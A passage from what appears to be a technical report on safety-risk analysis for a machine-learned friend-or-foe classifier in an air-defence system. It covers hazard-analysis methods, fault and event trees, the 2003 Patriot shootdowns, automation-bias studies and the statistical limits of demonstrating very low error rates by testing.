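| Set the threshold | Engineers use a far higher share of hostile tracks than the battery will meet | Too many friendly tracks score above the threshold | Recalculate the errors for the expected mix of tracks |
| Install the model | Compression moves scores across the threshold | Some friendly tracks become hostile | Compare labels before and after compression |

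A mistake in splitting the data gives the assessor an error rate that is too low, even though it might not make the classifier any worse. The assessor may then accept a risk that they would otherwise have rejected. An FMEA that covered only the finished software would miss this mistake.

Engineers often score each row of the table for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The likelihood score is mostly guesswork here because few teams have records of how often their analysts mislabel an aircraft with a broken transponder, so the table is more useful as a list of checks than as a way to rank fixes.

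FMEA also tends to consider one fault at a time. In hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from industrial process control, engineers instead apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to whatever flows through the system. Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapt this method to systems with learned components in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. For the air-defence system, engineers would use "late" to ask what happens if the correct label arrives after the missile has launched.

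### Tracing unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not a part broke. It is based on Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. Gregorian and Yoo, two active-duty military officers, wrote their master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), under her supervision. The thesis describes four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause them.

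In the air-defence example, one loss is the destruction of a friendly aircraft, and the corresponding hazard is that the battery engages a friendly track. The control loop begins with the radar, which observes the airspace and sends tracks to the classifier. The classifier labels each track and passes the label to the fire-control software, which uses it as the track's identity. The software commands the launcher, the interceptor changes what is in the airspace, and the radar reports the result. The operator supervises the loop through a screen that shows the tracks and labels, and can send a veto to the fire-control software.

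Analysts then consider each command in turn. They ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. Two unsafe control actions for this system are:

- The fire-control software orders a launch against a track that is a friendly aircraft.
- The operator vetoes the engagement of a friendly aircraft only after the interceptor has left.

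A wrong label from the classifier is the obvious cause of the unsafe launch order, but there are others. The tracking software might swap the labels of two aircraft when they cross paths. Or the classifier might correct a label from hostile to friendly as more radar returns arrive, while the launch queue keeps the old one. A test of the classifier alone would record no error in either case.

The operator's veto could come too late because the screen runs several seconds behind the radar, or because the operator is busy with another engagement. The link to the operator could also fail, and the fire-control software could then fire because it received no veto. Engineers could fix that by having the software hold fire whenever the link is down, but an enemy could then keep the battery from firing by jamming the link.

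STPA can start before a design is complete, when changes are still easy to make. But it depends heavily on the analysts' imagination, and it produces a list of scenarios without estimating how often each will happen.

### Correct outputs that cause harm

Smith and colleagues offer categories specifically for learned components. A *hazard contribution mode* is a way in which a component's output can help put the whole system into a dangerous state. It differs from a failure mode because some failures are harmless and some correct outputs are dangerous.

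Accuracy, meeting a requirement and safety are separate properties of a learned component. Suppose a missile's navigation component counts as accurate if its position estimate is within 10 metres of the true position, and meets its requirement if the estimate is within 50 metres. With friendly troops near the target, any error above 30 metres is unsafe. An error of 40 metres would then meet the requirement but endanger the troops.

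The categories combine two distinctions: whether the output is accurate, and whether the component is performing as its developers expected from validation. Smith and colleagues' examples are civilian, and the air-defence versions here are invented:

| Mode | Civilian example | Air-defence version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly locates lane markings that are no longer in force | The classifier correctly labels an enemy drone that is flying beside a friendly helicopter |
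| Expected with error | Known sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is | The classifier mislabels low-flying helicopters about as often as it did in testing |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone makes a turn that its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require the opposite turn | The classifier correctly identifies an enemy jet whose pilot is coming to surrender |
| Unexpected with error | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | The classifier labels a new type of allied drone hostile |

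An assessor who looks only at a classifier's measured error rate will miss both of the failure modes in which the classifier is accurate. The battery could shoot down the surrendering pilot even if the classifier made no mistakes.

The boundary between expected and unexpected failure modes is less firm, because it depends on how much the developers thought to test, but it does affect the remedy. Smith and colleagues suggest that better data and training can largely prevent the expected modes, while handling the unexpected ones depends more on monitoring during use and on backup systems that can override the component. They intend the categories to be used alongside FMEA and do not claim the set is complete.

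### The Naval Postgraduate School studies

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) summarises five linked projects on AI that advises crews on when to fire. It gives three reasons to expect safety problems: AI systems can behave unexpectedly, they depend on large amounts of representative data, and their operators have to trust them neither too much nor too little.

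Cruz and colleagues studied air and missile defence. The team of five students included two Missile Defense Agency employees and a Marine pilot. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed, and listed their safety concerns. One was that the system might record a miss as a kill and therefore not fire again. They traced the causes of the thirty concerns to system operation, AI programming, enemy attack and the interaction between people and machines.

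They then used fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures lead to an accident, to examine three scenarios:

- A crew defending the United States against a nuclear missile distrusts the AI's recommendation.
- A destroyer's software misjudges the drone swarm because of its training data.
- Two AI aids defending an airfield disagree about whether to deal with enemy bombers or cruise missiles first.

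The summary tables list 42 entries: 15 high risks, 18 moderate and 9 low. They include general computer hazards, such as power loss (low) and insider threats (high). The team's final ranking starts with "bias and focus drift", the risk that the software will settle on a satisfactory option before considering better ones. Poor training data is second and operators' lack of trust is third. The team gave all three the same severity score, so their order depends only on their estimated likelihood.

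That ranking is weak evidence. The team based the ratings on its members' experience and called the risks "unquantifiable" because the systems were hypothetical. Some ratings also conflict. The tables list failure to provide a timely recommendation as both low and high risk, and the conclusions describe the likelihood of bias as low before rating it medium-high.

The list of concerns is more useful than the ranking, but the scenarios concentrate on enemy attacks that get through. Mistaking a friendly for a threat is one of the thirty concerns, but none of the 42 rated entries specifically covers shooting down a crewed friendly aircraft. An assessor working on the air-defence example would have to add this hazard, which is the most important one.

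### Scoring protections instead of probability

Gregorian and Yoo wanted to replace the probability scale in the military's risk matrix. In 23 interviews with specialists across the Department of Defense, they heard about "pencil-whipping", or completing risk assessments without intending to reduce the risk. They also argue that nobody can estimate probabilities well for new technology. Boeing predicted one battery failure per 10 million flight hours for its 787 airliner, but the fleet had two battery fires within 52,000 hours.

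Their alternative scores the protections against each hazard or accident scenario. A design change that makes the cause less likely earns 3 points, a way to detect the problem and respond earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Each kind counts only once, so the maximum is 6 unless the protections eliminate the risk. To remain compatible with Military Standard 882E, they match the totals to its probability levels, from "frequent" at 0 to "improbable" at 6.

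Suppose the air-defence programme retrains its classifier on more helicopter tracks (3 points), adds a circuit that blocks launches at aircraft sending a valid friendly signal (2) and trains its operators to spot mistakes (1). The total is 6, so shooting down a friendly aircraft now counts as improbable and its risk rating drops to medium, even though nobody has measured the effect of these changes. Retraining would earn the same 3 points whether it halved the errors or removed 99% of them.

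The severity score is also flawed, because adding a protection can raise the assessed risk. Gregorian and Yoo rate how severe the accident would be with each protection in place, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), then average the ratings and round down. In their example of a mountain path, a guard rail makes a fall less likely but no less deadly, so it rates 1. A safety net makes the fall harmless, so it rates 4. The net alone gives a severity of 4, but adding the guard rail lowers the average to 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or "critical". Both protections are design changes, so the other score stays at 3. Adding the guard rail would therefore raise the assessed risk from low to serious on the safety standard's matrix.

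The method requires engineers to name a protection for each scenario, and it favours design changes over instructions to the crew. Those are good reasons to use it early in a programme, before there are any test data. But its scores are not probabilities, so an assessor should not use them as such in a calculation.

### Which failures have a rate

Testers can measure the rate of some failure modes by counting. For others, an assessor can only set an upper limit based on stated assumptions, such as the largest share of tracks that might come from an unfamiliar type of aircraft.

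Attacks don't fit either approach, because the enemy decides when they happen. Berzins points out that standard risk analysis implicitly assumes a constant probability, whereas hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace. An enemy who finds an attack that works may also save it for when it matters most. Testers can measure how often a known attack succeeds once someone tries it, but not how often an enemy will try it. Berzins calls for research into methods based on game theory, which would treat the enemy as a player choosing a strategy. Until such methods exist, an assessor can assume that the attack will come and estimate the harm it would do.

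| Failure mode | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassification | Measurable rate | Testers can count wrong labels on tracks that match the operational profile |
| Misplaced confidence | Measurable rate | Testers can count how often high-scoring labels are wrong; unfamiliar objects belong under distribution shift |
| Loss of accuracy from compression | Measurable rate | Both versions can process the same tracks, so testers can count the labels that change |
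| Distribution shift | Upper limit only | Testers can measure errors in conditions they can reproduce, but have to assume how often new conditions will occur |
| Gaps and label errors in training data | Upper limit only | Checking a sample limits the likely share of wrong labels, but the effect of a gap depends on how often the missing cases occur in use |
| Mismatch with sensors or other software | Upper limit only | One faulty update can affect every track until someone fixes it, so errors per track in past tests say little; checks on incoming data can limit the damage |
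| Deliberate deception | No meaningful frequency | The enemy chooses when to attack and can adapt to the defences |
| Poisoned data | No meaningful frequency | The enemy chooses whether to corrupt the data and when to exploit the result, and clean tests may show nothing |

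## Working out how a component error becomes an accident

The probability of an accident depends on more than the component's error rate, however well that rate is measured. When the air-defence classifier labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the aircraft is lost only if the operator also fails to veto the engagement and the interceptor hits. Safety engineers use fault trees and event trees to work out how often such a chain of events ends in an accident.

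### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, engineers put the accident at the top and ask what could cause it. They repeat the question for each cause until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them have to happen and with an OR gate if any one is enough.

In the running example, the top event is that the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. An AND gate below it joins three events: the fire-control software treats a friendly track as hostile, the operator does not veto the engagement, and the interceptor hits. The first event has its own OR gate, because the classifier might mislabel the track or the tracking software might give it another aircraft's label. Engineers multiply the probabilities at an AND gate, and can add them at an OR gate if they are all small.

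An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a ruptured pipe in a nuclear power plant. The analyst follows the rupture through the possible states of the plant to the release of radioactive material, and then to its effects on people downwind. The nuclear power industry produced some of the first detailed analyses of this kind.

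Event trees are convenient when the order of events matters, and fault trees when one event has many possible causes. Analysts often combine them by using a fault tree to estimate the probability of a single branch of an event tree.

### The error rate the classifier must meet

The initiating event in the example is the appearance of a friendly track, which happens 50,000 times over the system's service life. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 in 1,000 of these tracks and the operator fails to veto 10% of the resulting engagements. As before, the interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time.

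| What happens to the friendly track | Calculation | Number of tracks |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels it friendly | 50,000 × 0.999 | 49,950 |
| False-hostile error, and the operator vetoes | 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 45 |
| False-hostile error, no veto, and the interceptor misses | 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 1 |
| False-hostile error, no veto, and the interceptor hits | 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 4 |

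An accuracy of 99.9% on friendly aircraft sounds impressive, but this battery would be expected to shoot down four of them.

The analyst can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from the loss that the programme is willing to accept. If *p* is the false-hostile rate, then:

expected friendly losses = 50,000 × *p* × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4,000*p*

To keep expected losses to 0.001, *p* can be at most 0.001 / 4,000, or 2.5 in 10 million. If the operator misses half the errors instead of a tenth, expected losses rise to 20,000*p* and the limit on *p* falls to 5 in 100 million. At values this small, the expected number of losses almost equals the probability of losing at least one aircraft, so the target of 0.001 is at the boundary between serious and high risk in the military safety standard.

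These limits are very strict. At 2.5 errors in 10 million, the classifier would average 0.0125 false-hostile errors over its service life. Out of 80 such systems, about 79 would never mislabel a friendly aircraft. Demonstrating such a low rate would take millions of test tracks.

The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the tree. If the battery fires two interceptors at each target and their misses are independent, the kill probability rises to 96% and the classifier's limit drops slightly, to about 2.1 in 10 million. Other causes of a shootdown matter more because they count toward the same total of acceptable losses. If swapped labels in the tracking software account for half of that total, the classifier's limit falls by half, to 1.25 in 10 million.

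The error limit applies to each track as a whole rather than to each label. A classifier may relabel a track every few seconds as new radar returns arrive, which gives it many chances to be wrong about one aircraft. A track counts as an error if a mistaken hostile label ever lasts long enough for the battery to fire, so an error rate per label could make the system look much safer than it is.

### Shared causes

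Multiplying along the branches is valid only if each probability is conditional on the events before it. Paté-Cornell gives the general rule that the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*. The 10% in the example must therefore be how often the operator misses the error when the classifier has mislabelled a friendly track. The operator's average error rate over all tracks can be used only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a mistake by the classifier doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the operator.

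They probably aren't independent, because the classifier and the operator both rely on the radar. Suppose that one friendly track in ten has poor radar data, and that this makes the aircraft harder for both of them to identify:

| Radar data | Share of friendly tracks | False-hostile errors per 10 million tracks | Share of errors the operator would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 5% |
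| Poor | 10% | 16 | 55% |
| Average over all tracks | | 2.5 | 10% |

Both averages match the original calculation, which predicted 0.001 expected losses. But most of the classifier's errors now fall on the tracks where the operator is least able to catch them. The operator would miss 37% of the errors that actually occur, and expected losses would be about 0.0037, nearly four times the limit. A test team could easily overlook this if it planted false labels evenly across recorded tracks and counted the vetoes, because it would measure a miss rate of 10%.

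Shared training data can do even more damage. Suppose the programme adds a second classifier and lets the battery engage only if both label a track hostile. If each mislabels 1 friendly track in 2,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 friendly track in 4 million. That exactly meets the required limit of 2.5 in 10 million, which neither could approach alone. But if developers trained both on the same recordings, which contain few low-flying helicopters, both may mislabel the same helicopters. If the second classifier repeats just a tenth of the first one's errors, both will be wrong about 1 friendly track in 20,000, which is 200 times the limit.

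Paté-Cornell advises engineers to make the failures of redundant parts as independent as possible, and to look explicitly for outside events, such as earthquakes, that affect several parts at once. Jamming is one such event for an air-defence battery, because it can degrade the radar, the identification signals and the link to headquarters together. Dependence can also sometimes help. If a classifier's errors are mostly on things that people find easy to recognise, such as flocks of birds, the operator will catch more of them than the operator's average performance suggests.

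### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Rare errors among a huge number of friendly aircraft and checks that failed together both contributed to these losses.

The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, although they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, they engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. About 60 Patriot fire units were deployed, so the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". It noted that with so many opportunities, even very unlikely failures could lead to deaths.

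The panel was describing opportunities for error and did not count actual encounters. Multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 units gives about 2.5 million observations, but only if every unit could observe every flight. Even on that generous assumption, the Patriot's two shootdowns come to about 0.8 per million observations, roughly forty times the running example's limit of one shootdown per 50 million friendly tracks. The rate per sortie was about 1 in 20,000.

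The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of the Tornado's loss, and summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their system sent an identification query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, following their rules of engagement. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

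A fault in the Tornado's transponder contributed to both the wrong classification and the Patriot crew's failure to catch it. The fault was most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The missing transponder reply helped the Tornado meet the computer's criteria for a missile and left the Patriot crew without the clearest evidence that the aircraft was friendly.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The board believed this might also have made it harder for the battery to get the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. An analyst who treated the crew as an independent check on the computer would have missed both connections.

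Training weakened the check further. The board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

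More people looking at the screen would not necessarily have helped. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, according to a *Washington Post* report of December 2004 that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Three checkers who each miss one error in ten would all miss only one in a thousand if they were independent, but people with similar training who rely on similar data offer much less protection.

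The Patriot's classification software used coded rules, not a learned component. The Ministry of Defence describes the criteria as "programmed into the Patriot computer". Because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, they were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet them. The board could examine the criteria and conclude that they should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Investigators of an accident involving a learned classifier would have no such criteria to examine.

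The case is still good evidence about exposure and shared causes, since neither depends on how the software reaches its answer. But it cannot show which friendly aircraft a learned classifier would mislabel, or how often.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would not prevent every such loss, since people also shoot down friendly aircraft on their own judgement. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two US Navy F/A-18s and hit one. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

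### How often operators catch errors

The newest experiments with serving military personnel found distrust of AI rather than automation bias, which is the focus of much of the concern about human checks. *Black Box Warfare* (Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, 2026) tested a replica of an AI system that helps select targets in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

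This is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But it doesn't provide a miss rate for the event tree, because it compares two sources of advice. Someone can trust a computer less than a colleague and still fail to notice when the computer is wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring missed errors. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, the cadets usually received advice that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

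In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Both percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of being misled (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians had an 18.2% chance (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences between the groups.

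The cadets' 8.3% counts only people who *changed* their answer, so it isn't directly comparable to the 10% in the running example. A cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy had no reason to switch when the AI gave the same wrong answer, and an operator who made that mistake would not veto the engagement. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, about 23% of their first answers were wrong. Together with the 8% who switched, about 31% of cases with wrong advice would have ended in a wrong identification.

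The same problem affects the finding on excessive distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, but that figure appears to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. The figure is therefore weak evidence that operators would veto the engagement of real enemies, although a distrustful operator certainly could.

Civilian participants given a harder task did much worse. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot that presented itself as capable but fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random.

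When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants could not check the evidence again, whereas an operator may still have a radar picture to look at. Holbrook and colleagues also warn that the task does not resemble real military threat detection.

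*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) has the largest sample. Its survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries supplied the civilian comparison group. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures are not error rates, because they include switches that corrected a mistake.

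The Australian Army Research Centre watched participants make lethal-force decisions in realistic simulations and cautioned that people may not always take data from an AI aid into account.

### What to assume about the veto

None of these experiments tested a veto, in which the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. In the aircraft task, a participant who did nothing kept their own answer. In the air-defence system, the operator sees the classifier's answer first and has to act in time to stop the launch. An operator who is distracted or undecided will therefore let the missile fire, which is a reason to expect more missed errors than in the cadet experiment. Better training, more time and an independent source of information could all reduce the number of missed errors.

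An analyst can still calculate how much the assumption matters:

| Share of false-hostile errors the operator misses | Highest acceptable false-hostile rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 in 1 million |
| 10% | 2.5 in 10 million |
| 31% (rough estimate from the cadet experiment) | 8 in 100 million |
| 50% | 5 in 100 million |
| 100% (the veto never works) | 2.5 in 100 million |

The published experiments do not justify assuming that operators fail to veto only 10% of the classifier's errors. Without measurements from the system's own crews, an analyst should show the result for 50% and for 100%, the only figure that assumes no unmeasured benefit from the veto. Moving from 10% to 100% makes the limit on the classifier's error rate ten times stricter. A classifier that mislabels 1 friendly track in 1,000 exceeds even the limit calculated with 10% by a factor of 4,000, so no plausible veto could make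 up for it.

The operator's miss rate may also rise when the classifier's errors are hardest to spot. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people who deferred to the robot were initially less confident (49 out of 100) than those who did not (66). Poor radar data could have the same effect on an operator, which would produce the kind of shared failure in the earlier calculation.

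Improving the classifier may also weaken the operator's veto. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. The operator of a classifier that met the limit of 2.5 in 10 million would almost never have a reason to doubt it. An analyst who measures how well the veto works with an error-prone prototype, then combines that figure with the finished product's error rate, will probably underestimate the risk.

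### Analysing the operator and the machine together

Engineers can look for shared causes before any crew is available for testing. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) adapts a design method for the Navy's weapon safety reviews. It combines 31 possible root causes of AI failure with at least 15 weapon functions, from storage to detonation, which gives at least 465 combinations to assess. An event tree with that many starting points would be unreadable, so an analyst would have to group similar scenarios, as Paté-Cornell recommends.

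In interdependence analysis, engineers break a mission into tasks and list in a table who performs each one and who could support them. They colour each entry by ability: green for able to do the task, yellow for able but not perfectly reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. They then ask whether the person and the machine can observe, predict and direct each other's actions. The table helps them find tasks that can be done in only one way, where a single failure could make the mission fail.

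For the air-defence system, an engineer might notice that the operator can observe the classifier's label but not the radar returns behind it, cannot predict a launch because the screen has no countdown, and can direct the system only through the veto.

Nagy and Miller apply the method to the same invented delivery robots as the Navy study of hazard analysis. Their control screen lets the user check the recipient visually, take manual control, abort the delivery or switch from learned recognition to a conventional method. The aim, as in that study, is to reduce the robot's autonomy. But the visual check is not independent of the neural network if both rely on the same camera, since mud on the lens could defeat both. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colour ratings are subjective, and a green square for "operator can veto" does not show how often the operator will do so in time.

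In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (December 2025) give more attention to how an error spreads. They draw the human and the machine as two parallel loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where information passes from one loop to the other and examine each through several "lenses". One lens covers whether people use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Another covers the machine, including whether its output is accurate, stays stable when the input changes slightly, and degrades gracefully in unfamiliar conditions. Analysts then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

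Larwood and colleagues work through the example of an invented AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If a recommendation is incomprehensible, controllers may trust the assistant too little and start to ignore it, or trust it too much and accept its advice without understanding it. They trace the incomprehensible recommendations to unfamiliar data and to a recommended sequence that keeps changing when the input changes slightly.

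The air-defence classifier could cause similar trouble. If a friendly track's score hovers around the threshold, its label may flicker between friendly and hostile until the operator starts ignoring the changes. Engineers could make the software hold a label until the score has moved clearly past the threshold, but a wrong label would then stay on the screen longer.

Both methods help an analyst find missing branches and shared causes, but neither produces probabilities. Only trials with real crews can supply the miss rate. Testers would have to plant false-hostile labels during simulated engagements, use the screens and time limits that crews will have in service, and concentrate the labels on the kinds of track that the classifier gets wrong. Even then, the trials may overestimate how well the veto works, because a crew that sees several planted errors in an afternoon learns to look for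 them, whereas a crew in the field could serve for years without seeing one.

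## Estimating the error rate from tests

If the operator misses a tenth of the air-defence classifier's errors, the classifier must mislabel no more than 2.5 friendly tracks in 10 million. A test of ordinary size, which runs the classifier on recorded friendly tracks and counts how many it labels hostile, cannot show that it meets this limit, because many classifiers that are far too dangerous to field would also almost never make a mistake in such a test.

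### What an error-free test supports

Assume that the classifier has a fixed probability *p* of mislabelling any friendly track, and that the test tracks are independent. The probability of labelling one track correctly is 1 − *p*, and the probability of labelling *n* tracks correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the classifier makes no errors, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run unlikely. For 95% confidence, they draw the line at a probability of 5%:

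(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is very close to 3 / *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| False-hostile rate to demonstrate | Share of errors the operator misses | Error-free tracks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 in 10 million | 10% | 12 million |
| 5 in 100 million | 50% | 60 million |
| 2.5 in 100 million | 100% | 120 million |

One air-defence system meets 50,000 friendly tracks in its service life, so 12 million tracks is as many as 240 systems would ever meet.

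A test on 3,000 tracks without a single error supports a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 but no lower, although the classifier may be much better than that. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, with the operator missing 10% of the errors and the interceptor hitting 80% of the time, the expected friendly losses are 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.8, or four aircraft.

The 95% means that a classifier whose error rate is at or above the limit would make at least one error in a test this long at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the classifier is good enough, which also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

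If the classifier makes one error, testers add the probability of exactly one error to the left side of the equation:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The upper bound on *p* then rises from about 3 / *n* to 4.74 / *n*. After two errors it is 6.30 / *n*.

| Errors in the test | Upper bound after 12 million tracks | Expected friendly losses at that bound | Tracks needed to demonstrate 2.5 in 10 million |
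|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 in 10 million | 0.0010 | 12 million |
| 1 | 4.0 in 10 million | 0.0016 | 19 million |
| 2 | 5.2 in 10 million | 0.0021 | 25 million |

A single error therefore means the test has not met its target, but a longer test might meet it. The testers should decide in advance how many errors would trigger an extension, because extending a test only when the result is disappointing gives a poor classifier extra chances to pass. Developers also cannot retrain the classifier on the track it got wrong, repeat the same test and report zero errors, because the new version was trained on part of that test.

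Classifiers that are better than required can also fail the test. A classifier with an error rate of half the limit has only a 22% chance of classifying 12 million tracks without an error. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass therefore has to aim for an error rate well below the limit.

### The 1993 case against relying on tests

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not demonstrate the very low failure rates that some software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure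 is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concluded that engineers could justify stronger claims by combining testing with reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, but that they still could not justify claims of ultra-high dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, recommends probabilistic testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

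The air-defence classifier is easier to test than flight software in that a computer can almost instantly replay a track that an aircraft may take minutes to fly. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for similar systems, which receive inputs rarely but which testers can run quickly. They calculated that if a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. At a tenth of a second each, testing the classifier on 12 million tracks would take two weeks.

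Finding 12 million suitable tracks is harder. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign. If each sortie provided one independent track, the testers would need recordings from nearly 300 such campaigns. Someone would also have to establish the true identity of each aircraft. Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

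### Adding evidence from before the test

One reply to the 1993 argument is that engineers know something about a system before they test it. They may know how similar systems performed or how carefully the team built this one. Bayesian inference uses this prior evidence to assign a probability to each possible error rate, then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that rate predicts the test results.

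The weakness is that few assessors can defend a probability for every possible rate. *Conservative* Bayesian inference requires them to state only what they can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest. For example, an assessor may state a probability θ that the error rate is no higher than some very good value, ε. The worst case for the claim is that a good classifier has a rate of exactly ε, and that a bad one is only just above the limit *p*, where it has the best chance of passing the test undetected. After *n* tracks without an error, the probability that the classifier meets the limit is therefore at least:

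θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Let *p* be 2.5 in 10 million and ε a tenth of that, or 1 in 40 million. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the error rate is at most ε needs 3.3 million error-free tracks to become 95% sure that it is at most *p*, instead of the 12 million needed without prior evidence. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 13 million, so the prior evidence saves no testing.

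A small test hardly changes the assessor's confidence. After 3,000 error-free tracks, the assessor who started 90% sure is 90.01% sure. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, so a reviewer should ask where the 90% came from. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the prior knowledge these methods need is hard to gather for machine learning. It is hard to see what could make anyone 90% sure that a newly trained classifier mislabels only 1 friendly track in 40 million.

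The remaining 10% chance of a bad classifier also puts expected losses above the limit, even after a passed test. If the bad classifier mislabels 1 track in 3,000, it has a 37% chance of passing the 3,000-track test, so a pass lowers the probability of having the bad classifier only from 10% to about 4%. That classifier would cause 1.3 friendly losses on average, so a 4% chance of having it adds about 0.05 expected losses, 50 times the limit.

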